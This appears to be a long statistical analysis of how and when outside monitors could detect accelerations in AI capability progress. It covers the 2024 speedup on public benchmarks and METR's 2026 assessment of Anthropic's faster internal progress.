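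The alarm is late by design, so if progress runs at five times the old pace, capabilities will advance by what would have taken fifteen months before the three months are over. Anterola and colleagues also point out that the measured gain happened before the new model could contribute to research, so the next gain may be faster. They say external audits may be necessary, because the calculation normally uses release dates and a company could avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release.

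A monitor can use both kinds of alarm. In the example of 1,000 periods, the early detector with a 38% false alarm rate leads to 432 inquiries. Suppose each inquiry ends with an independent check that has a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power. The check confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms and 17 of the 342 false ones, so 83% of confirmed alarms are correct, compared with 67% for a single test with a 5% false alarm rate. However, the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 speedups instead of 10. Nearly four out of five inquiries find nothing, which people will tolerate only if inquiries require few resources.

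These figures assume that the second check is independent of the first. Fitting another curve to the same scores would repeat many of the same errors. Models that finish training after the first alarm provide a better check because the random variation in their scores is new, but the monitor has to wait for them. Records of a developer's training compute can be available sooner and can show whether more compute explains the rise.

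## The acceleration of 2024 and when outsiders saw it

In their 2024 study of text prediction, Ho and colleagues looked for a past speedup but could not determine whether one had occurred. They estimated separate rates of algorithmic progress before and after the start of a chosen year, then compared the doubling times. For every cutoff year from 2016 to 2020, estimated progress was faster after the cutoff, but the difference was usually marginal and was pronounced only for 2017.

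A cutoff at the start of 2018 does not show a similar difference, as it should if the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, had permanently raised the pace. Data are also sparse before 2017, so a few models determine the earlier rate, and the largest of five differences can be large by chance. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup but could not rule out a smaller one.

Their results also show how much precision is lost by splitting a dataset. When they left out the Transformers, which removed about half the data, the central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, close to the original 8.4, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency is getting worse.

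### The evidence for a break

The evidence for a speedup in 2024 is much stronger. Ho and colleagues ran their 2025 detector on real benchmark scores, and it placed a bend in the capability frontier in April 2024 (one figure caption gives March). The frontier's slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. The detector was set to flag a speedup only if the slope rose by a factor of at least 2, so it did not flag this one, even with about a year and a half of data after the bend.

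Ho and colleagues also asked what a forecaster would have predicted at the start of September 2024. They chose that date as the worst case, just before reasoning models arrived. A straight line fitted to the frontier up to then slightly underestimates the following year's models. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

METR's time horizons also grew faster, but estimates of the speedup differ. Kwa and colleagues found that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024, a speedup of 1.75 times. Epoch AI finds a speedup in time horizons of only 1.4 times, starting in October 2024, compared with 1.9 times for the ECI, starting in April. The forum post *METR time horizons* estimates that growth rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. That is a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6, or a speedup of 2.1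 times.

The most thorough comparison is Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which covered four measures. The table includes the date from which Epoch AI tested its curves on later models.

| Measure | What it contains | First forecast date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with data from March 2022 | June 2024 | Faster |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly software tasks, on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 | Faster |
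| Combined Math Index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | Faster |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | One straight line fits best |

On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Besides the jump mentioned earlier, Epoch AI found that the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. A rough check with its published ECI scores gives a similar ratio. For non-reasoning models, the score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.2 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 5.8 points a year. For reasoning models, it rose from 136.4 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 14.8 points a year, 2.6 times as fast.

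The WeirdML results were inconclusive, partly because the baseline was short. The first forecast date also falls after reasoning models had arrived, so none of the forecasts can be used to test whether the old trend alone would have predicted those models.

### When a monitor could have known

A reconstruction from the same ECI scores shows roughly when the evidence became sufficient. It assumes that the old trend rose by 9 points a year, the middle of the range given earlier, and passed through GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.25 on 9 April 2024. The last column shows the gap that would result if the slope rose by a factor of 1.95 without any jump.

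| Model | Released | Months since April bend | ECI | Points above old trend | Expected from a steeper slope alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 1.5 | 132.3 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 5 | 136.4 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 8 | 142.3 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 12 | 146.8 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 | 150.0 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19 | 154.0 | 12.2 | 13.7 |

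By the release of o1, the gap was more than four times the 2-point scatter assumed in the earlier index example, so eight months of data were probably enough to detect the speedup. The lag formula gives a similar answer. With that scatter and eight record-setting models a year, detecting a rise from 9 to 17.5 points a year takes six months with a very long baseline and eight months with a two-year baseline. If the monitor also has to search for the date of the bend, detection takes 11 months with the two-year baseline.

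However, the reconstruction overstates how well a monitor would have performed in 2024, because the scores draw on benchmark results collected up to December 2025, many of which nobody had at the time. The old slope was also estimated with hindsight. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later, the score rose by only 1.5 points. Someone who started the baseline at GPT-4 would have estimated a much slower old pace and therefore a much larger speedup.

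### When people reported it

The first public mention of the acceleration came in METR's original time horizon paper, which Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* dates to 19 March 2025. After OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, METR tested it and found that capabilities were improving even faster than the paper had reported. The next table gives the delay from each of the two dates Epoch AI found, April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for the time horizon.

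| Report | Published | Lag from April 2024 | Lag from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's paper mentions a possible speedup | March 2025 | 11 months | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues report a factor of 1.95 | December 2025 | 20 months | 14 months |
| Epoch AI reports strong evidence on three measures | April 2026 | 24 months | 18 months |

Epoch AI's shorter notice of the 90% acceleration is undated, but its data include a model released on 17 December 2025, so it cannot have been published much earlier than the entry in the second row.

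Even METR recognized the acceleration gradually. The main finding of its 2025 paper was a steady doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) still describes the growth measured during 2025 as consistent with historical trends, although it also gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

Counting from April 2024, even the first mention of the speedup took about four times as long as the two to three months in Ho and colleagues' simulations. The simulated monitor already had a method for measuring capability, while outsiders in 2024 had neither the time horizon nor the method behind the ECI. METR published the first time horizon series and the first hint of a speedup in the same paper, so the delay depended more on when someone built a suitable measure than on how quickly evidence accumulated. With a working index, a careful monitor could probably have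 reported the speedup around the start of 2025.

The starting date is uncertain too. The first models that Epoch AI lists with reasoning training, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the fitted bend, so reasoning models cannot have caused a speedup that began in April. But the fitted date may be too early, because the detector fits a bent line with no jump. If progress jumped in September and also became steeper, the fit would place the bend before September to account for the jump. With an added slope of 8.5 points a year, a jump of 3.5 points would move the bend back by 3.5 ÷ 8.5 years, or about five months.

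But Gemini 1.5 Pro was already 4 points above the old trend in May 2024, which suggests something had changed before reasoning models. Its 90% interval, from 125.2 to 134.0, includes the old trend's value of 128.4, so this is weak evidence. We cannot tell from the scores whether the speedup began in spring or autumn, and the choice of start date changes the measured lag by about half a year.

### What time horizons can and cannot show

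A single model's time horizon reveals little about a change in pace because the estimate is so uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That estimate was twice GPT-5.2's two months earlier. The ends of the interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 11 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days, or more than two years at the old seven-month pace.

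The interval is this wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To estimate a time horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

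Corrections to the method also change the trend. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a fix that lowered recent models' time horizon estimates by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 estimate fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, which is consistent with this fix. A 20% cut equals about a month of progress at the post-2024 pace, and cutting recent models' estimates makes the trend less steep.

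Changing the tasks had a larger effect. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reports them.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 (older models keep their old estimates) |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
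| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

For models since 2023, growth looks about 1.26 times as fast on the new task suite as on the old one, even though the two fits use mostly the same AI models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties. A monitor who compared an earlier growth rate from the old suite with a later one from the new suite would therefore report a modest speedup caused only by the change in tasks.

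Long tasks are the scarcest part of the suite. METR increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human working times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks were 50% too high, they would raise the strongest models' time horizons by about the same proportion and leave older models unaffected. That would add almost two months of apparent progress at the post-2024 pace.

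Collecting more data on how long tasks take people would be expensive. Lee notes that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Also, few experienced programmers can set aside several weeks for such a task.

Existing tasks can measure more progress if the required success rate is higher. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a suite with almost no room left at 50% success still has plenty at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, while its 80% time horizon was about 4 hours. The two success rates can also give different impressions of the trend. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it, or slightly below, at 80%.

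METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluate public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and warn in the rest of their title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

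### An exponential or something faster?

A time horizon trend that keeps bending upwards on a logarithmic scale is growing faster than exponentially. Some forecasters expect this because, as Todd summarises their argument, a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting weeks should also manage tasks lasting months. A reader of his article objected that a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well is not necessarily as good as a senior one at directing a project for years.

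Epoch AI's comparison fairly convincingly rules out a single exponential since 2023, but it does not establish that growth keeps accelerating. Removing a single model, or a block covering a tenth of the data, could change which of the accelerating curves ranked first.

These curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose the time horizon is now 4 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 32 hours after one year and 256 hours after two. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it will reach 42 hours after one year and about 1,660 hours after two. The difference after one year is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for Opus 4.6. The difference after two years would be obvious if anyone could measure it, but the hardest tasks in the suite that METR used for Opus 4.6 take people only about 30 hours.

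### Faster algorithms or more compute?

The bend is in capability, so faster growth in compute could explain it. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains from reasoning models had come largely without larger training runs. If they are right, most of the speedup counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here, and the bend understates how much that progress sped up.

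The table applies the earlier correction to Ho and colleagues' two slopes, assuming that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year both before and after the break. All contributions are in capability units per year.

| k | From compute | From algorithms before | From algorithms after | Speedup in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 3.0x |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 4.4x |
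| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 7.6x |

The uncertainty about k mostly cancelled in the earlier comparison of two periods, but it does not here, because compute accounts for half or more of the old slope and leaves only a small remainder to compare with the new rate. A small error in the old slope would greatly change the 7.6, so it is not a credible estimate of how much faster algorithms improved.

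The corrected figures still include gains from longer thinking and uncounted reinforcement learning. Marcus suspects that code interpreters and other tools around the model account for much of the more recent improvement. The time horizon cannot separate these causes because it measures only whether the model completed the task.

### Lasting change or one-off gain

After reasoning models arrived, the gap from the old trend kept growing, which a jump alone would not explain, but it grew more slowly than a steeper slope alone would predict. A straight line through the six gaps in the reconstruction starts at 3.7 points and rises by 5.6 points a year. This suggests a jump of almost 4 points plus a new pace of 14.6 points a year, about 1.6 times the old one. The size of the jump depends heavily on GPT-4 Turbo's score, which sets the level of the old trend, but the combination of a jump and a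 faster pace agrees with what Epoch AI found.

The faster pace also lasted. Todd reported in spring 2026 that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on the ECI's post-2024 trend, about two years after the acceleration. METR measured a further speedup at Anthropic relative to the company's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae.

The unusually rapid growth that began in 2024 may have a temporary cause, even if it lasts two years. *METR time horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

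The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker support for a general speedup than it appears. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a shared measurement artefact may explain the 2024 acceleration in both, because model development influences which benchmarks people create and use. The essay does not show that this happened. The artefact would also have to become stronger in both measures at about the same time, and the most likely cause of that would be the shift towards training on tasks with checkable answers.

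### Progress on checkable tasks

Part of the apparent speedup may therefore be specific to such tasks, which extend beyond mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. But exam questions and METR's tasks both leave out much of ordinary work. Transformer lists several differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work that METR acknowledges: computers score the tasks, the model does not have to work with or against others, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

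Naam argues that the resulting gap is large. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR time horizons gives roughly 9 and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Some gap was to be expected, since METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may work up to ten times as fast.

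These figures describe how capable models were in 2026, not how the pace of progress changed in 2024. Naam also makes a more relevant claim, that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate.

No comparable record of real research work or judgement starts before 2024. METR's new tasks cannot yet show a change since then, because the result of zero useful evaluations is only a baseline, and an older model would probably have scored zero too. The evidence supports a lasting speedup on tasks with checkable answers, but it does not show whether other tasks had a similar speedup.

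## The acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025

The evidence for the 2024 acceleration came from public benchmark scores. To look for a later acceleration at Anthropic, METR could also use the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae, and published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

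METR was far from certain of this figure, writing in passages quoted by thezvi that a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Scripps News reports that METR's team disagreed on some points, but the group believed the rate had doubled.

### How METR arrived at its estimate

The main measurement uses the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, this index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these scores with Epoch AI's public dataset, but the two overlap little, so a point on the AECI is not directly comparable to a point on the public ECI. To check for an acceleration, Anthropic compares slopes, as Ho and colleagues' detector does, but places the bend at a chosen earlier model.

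METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic's models gained about as much in the latest year as in the two years before it. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's overall judgement rather than the result of a statistical fit.

METR also saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

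The unreleased models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR's graph also includes an early version of Model 3. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and this early version each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model.

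The factor of 1.9 is the speedup in capability growth, so algorithmic progress may have sped up more. If algorithms accounted for 54% of Anthropic's earlier capability growth, the share Ho and colleagues estimate, and its compute kept growing at the old pace, then algorithmic progress sped up by a factor of (1.9 − 0.46) ÷ 0.54, or about 2.7. The ends of METR's interval give 1.9 and 4.3. The conversion is rough because the 54% share comes from a different index and describes the industry as a whole.

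### Break date, baseline and choice of models

The ratio depends on several choices, and Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that changing the method shifts METR's estimate by more than the interval. dprkay uses a recent trend of 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15.3 if the ratio is 1.9. To see how much the break date matters, suppose that Anthropic's best score rose by exactly 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026. The table shows the slope after the break that would produce this rise, depending on when the break came and whether it included a jump.

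| Break | Jump at the break | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio to old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None | 29 | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | None | 34 | 2.2 |
| April 2026 | None | 43 | 2.8 |
| April 2026 | 5.8 points | 31 | 2.0 |
| April 2026 | 9 points | 25 | 1.6 |
| April 2026 | 13.7 points | 15.3 | 1.0 |

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which many people regard as a jump. In the last row, the jump accounts for the whole acceleration, but only if it is 13.7 points. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line through its earlier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. A 5.8-point jump leaves the later slope at about twice the old one. Scores from the second half of 2026 are so informative because a jump and a steeper trend both fitted the data in April, but only a steeper trend can account for most of what followed.

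dprkay's fits to the actual graph give a more moderate speedup. With a jump at Mythos and the Sonnet models left out, the later slope is 1.63 times the old one. If the slope changes only ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio is 1.69. Such a delay is plausible, because researchers need time to learn how to use a stronger model and the models they train with its help take time to finish. dprkay thinks that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached about twice that pace only recently.

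The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's slope through Opus 4.6 was 13.6 points a year, while Anterola and colleagues used an old trend of 16 to test their alarm. Dividing the newer slope of 29 by these gives ratios of 2.1 and 1.8. Infobae reports a more serious concern from METR, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the old trend of 16 was a fifth below Anthropic's normal pace, the company is now improving only 1.5 times as fast as normal.

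The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that Anthropic publishes alongside a model, gave a ratio of about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newest internal models, which had not yet been released. The choice of released models can also change the result. Without Mythos, dprkay finds a recent slope of 34.8 points a year for the Opus models, steeper than the slope for the Mythos models. The two slopes cannot both last long, because the weaker Opus series would overtake Mythos. Anthropic may have used Mythos to train the later Opus models, in which case part of the Opus slope comes from distillation.

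dprkay also considers whether the whole acceleration could be noise, since the individual scores have large error bars. METR's interval makes this unlikely if the errors are independent, because even its lower end is well above 1. It offers less protection against an error that affects all recent models alike, such as benchmarks that happen to suit current training methods.

### What people could know, and when

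The next table counts months from the middle of October 2025.

| Date | Event | Months since the break |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card gives roughly 1.9x to 4.3x | 6 |
| 8 May 2026 | METR criticises Anthropic's February risk report | 7 |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic reports faster research, but not twice as fast | 10 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 system card gives a speedup of at least 1.5x | 11 |
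| Before 5 November 2026 | Haiku 5.5 system card gives about 1.7x | Under 13 |
| 5 November 2026 | METR reports 1.9x | 13 |

In its May review, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a large speedup before AI could do all of the research. It also thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. METR's review identified a gap in the argument that later turned out to matter, although it did not show that an acceleration was under way.

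According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July and disclosed Model 2. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* says the report showed capability growing faster than linearly.

The lag formula roughly estimates when insiders had enough data to detect the acceleration. METR's interval implies that, after a year of data and with a 19-month baseline, its estimate was about four to five standard errors above "no change". If models had arrived at an even pace, the estimate would have reached the required 2.49 standard errors after six to seven and a half months, between mid-April and the end of May 2026. Insiders who also had to search for the date of the break would have needed eight to ten months. These figures apply only to insiders who had all of Anthropic's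 scores as soon as training ended.

By that reckoning, Anthropic's August report came at the end of the range or a few months after it. But in April, the company's system card for Mythos Preview had already given a slope ratio of roughly 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. That estimate relied heavily on a single new model, so it could not rule out a jump.

The lag for outsiders depends on what they accept as evidence. Those who trusted Anthropic's system cards had a first figure after six months, although a single jump could have produced it. They had a more cautious figure of at least 1.5x after 11 months. An independent estimate took 13 months. Anyone relying only on released models still could not rule out a single jump at Mythos when METR published, as thezvi acknowledges.

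METR added little delay once it had the data. It published a week after its work at Anthropic ended, and at most about two months after training finished on Model 4. But it started the assessment ten months after the break. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company had approached METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. An assessment that started in May would have had data on far fewer models, but by the calculation above it might already have found a speedup.

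### Released models and the industry frontier

Mythos Preview stood out less against other companies' models than against Anthropic's earlier ones. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that it was a month or two ahead of the industry trend on many high-quality benchmarks, and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark where memorised answers may have raised its score. On tests of hacking ability, it was at most a few weeks ahead and essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

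A lead of one or two months is only about 1 to 2.5 points on the public ECI, where the frontier has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Individual record-setting models scatter around that trend by about as much. An outside monitor therefore had no good reason to report a new speedup in the industry frontier when Mythos Preview came out.

The frontier also stayed close to its trend later in the year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and its earlier figure was 15. At those rates, the best score would have reached 165 or 166 by early September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. If the whole frontier had sped up 1.9-fold in October 2025, the best score would have been about 176 to 178.

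This does not contradict METR's finding. A company that is behind can speed up without moving the frontier. For example, a company that starts 6 points behind and gains 13.7 points a year on the leader needs more than five months to catch up. The ECI also leaves out unreleased models, and much of METR's evidence came from those. But the result shows that the acceleration was not common to all leading companies' released models, or at least was too small to appear in their best scores.

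### METR's explanation and the redactions

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but outsiders could not have ruled this out. Mythos's price, about five times that of earlier models, suggested that it was about five times as large. If its training run also used five times as much compute, Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168 implies a gain of 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. That is about 7 points on the ECI scale, more than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's old AECI trend. The two scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a single large training run could have produced most of the apparent jump.

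dprkay still finds the size of the jump puzzling. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came out later and scored only about a point above the old trend. One possible explanation is that Mythos's compute was on trend while Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with less compute than the trend implied. Compute could then explain the gap between the two series without having grown faster overall.

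METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, although Infobae notes that this figure is very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working on its own. Anthropic's automation index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, similarly shows growing use under human supervision. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the break may have a different cause from most of the speedup a year later.

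The percentage is AI's share of the extra progress, not of all progress. If Anthropic moves at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the company would move at 1.18 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The table gives this factor for METR's central estimate and both ends of its overall range, and includes a lower share for comparison.

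| Total speedup | Effect of AI if it causes 80% | Effect of AI if it causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.9x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 3x | 2.1x | 1.5x |

The measured speedup surprised some close observers. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Because METR's conclusion went against its team's expectations, it is less likely to be a result of confirmation bias.

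Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Its findings did depend on them. Infobae reports that METR said the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

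The redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He argued for keeping the details of the speedup private because they are commercially sensitive and publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

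His second reason is strong for anyone worried about fast progress, but it applies to some information more than to other information. A description of a new training method could help a competitor. A figure for how much of the speedup came from hiring would help a competitor far less, and it would help outsiders judge METR's explanation. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text was of each kind.

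METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News reports that AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. A finding that Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before might appeal to investors, though it also raises safety concerns. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, so the more likely source of bias is Anthropic's choice of which evidence readers could see.

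### A late doubling?

Another explanation, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's pace doubled once, as OpenAI's had in 2024. If this is right, Anthropic's new pace is a delayed effect of methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning, and it would not necessarily keep rising as AI takes on more of the research.

OpenAI's scores on the public ECI fit the first half of this account reasonably well.

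| OpenAI models | Rise in best score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 125.8 to 128.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 128.8 to 150.0 | 17 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150.0 to 167 | 16 |

OpenAI's pace rose sharply in 2024 and then stayed about the same. Starting the baseline at GPT-4 makes the earlier pace look too slow, which exaggerates the increase, so it appears to be much more than a doubling. The lack of a second acceleration is more relevant, because OpenAI's scores should have risen faster in the last period if AI assistance had doubled the pace of research at every leading company. However, the table covers only released models, and including unreleased models made a difference at Anthropic.

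METR's concern about the baseline also supports the idea of a late doubling. If Anthropic's growth was unusually slow until 2025, part of the acceleration is a return to normal. Mythos Preview's modest lead over the industry trend is consistent with this, since a company catching up would be far above its own old trend but close to the industry's.

The arrival of reasoning training does not explain the timing of the break, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months earlier, in February 2025. A gradual increase in the amount of reinforcement learning might explain it. Anthropic's old AECI slope of about 15 points a year also looks much like the industry's pace after the 2024 acceleration. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic's pace had already doubled before the break. But the scales are not directly comparable, so this is weak evidence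 until someone puts Anthropic's old and new models on the public index and compares the slopes there.

METR's staff interviews suggest that AI was the main cause, but the interviewees did not all agree. dprkay counts 11 researchers quoted in the report. Two mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third favours an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which METR describes only as a non-AI factor. A few quotations cannot establish how large each factor was.

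Both explanations could be correct. A late shift to more reinforcement learning could have caused the break in October 2025, and AI assistance could have added to the pace in 2026. This would match METR's view that other causes were important at first and dprkay's view that the acceleration grew during the year. On the published evidence, this combination is at least as plausible as either explanation alone.

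Future scores could help distinguish them. If the pace doubled only once, the AECI would keep rising by about 29 points a year. If AI assistance instead keeps raising the pace, from twice the old rate in October 2026 to three times a year later, the AECI would be only 2.7 points above the steady path after six months, little more than the scatter of a single model. After a year, it would be about 9 points above. Distinguishing the two paths would therefore probably take most of 2027. A gradual slowdown in other sources of progress could also hide a growing contribution from AI.

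Existing internal records might settle the question sooner. Anthropic could compare the dates of its main efficiency gains with the dates when each research team began to rely heavily on AI. If the gains came first, or were just as large in teams that used little AI, that would be evidence for a late doubling. Scores for OpenAI's unreleased models would provide a second test, because a matching acceleration there in 2026 would be hard to explain as Anthropic catching up. Records of how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning would show whether Anthropic made the same expansion about a year after OpenAI.

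### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

Whether AI caused the speedup also affects how to interpret Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August risk report, as quoted in the LessWrong post, refers to "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which compares current progress with the past. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) instead summarises the company as believing that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

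These tests can give different answers. On METR's central figures, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, so it has almost reached a doubling compared with the past. But its progress is only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is clearly below a doubling. The second test is stricter whenever something other than AI contributes to the speedup. If hiring or better data raises the old pace by a fifth, for example, Anthropic has to reach 2.4 times its old pace with AI to pass the second test.

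The measurement period also matters. By mid-July 2026, nine months after the break, the latest twelve months would have included three at the old pace and nine at the new one. If the new pace was 1.9 times the old, that adds up to 20 months of progress at the old pace. The lower end of METR's interval gives 16.5 months and the upper end about 28. A monitor measuring progress over the full year would therefore probably not have found that Anthropic had passed 24 months by then, while one measuring the current rate could have seen the crossing much earlier.

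Anthropic reported in August that the models of July 2026 had not crossed the threshold. METR judged that they plausibly had, in a review of that report published on the same day as METR's assessment. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed it by November. Because the estimate is so close to 2, the disagreement is partly about definitions, and more precise measurement alone would not resolve it.

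The delay matters in practice whichever definition is right. If the models crossed the threshold by mid-July, outsiders learned of it almost four months later. In that time, at about twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months.

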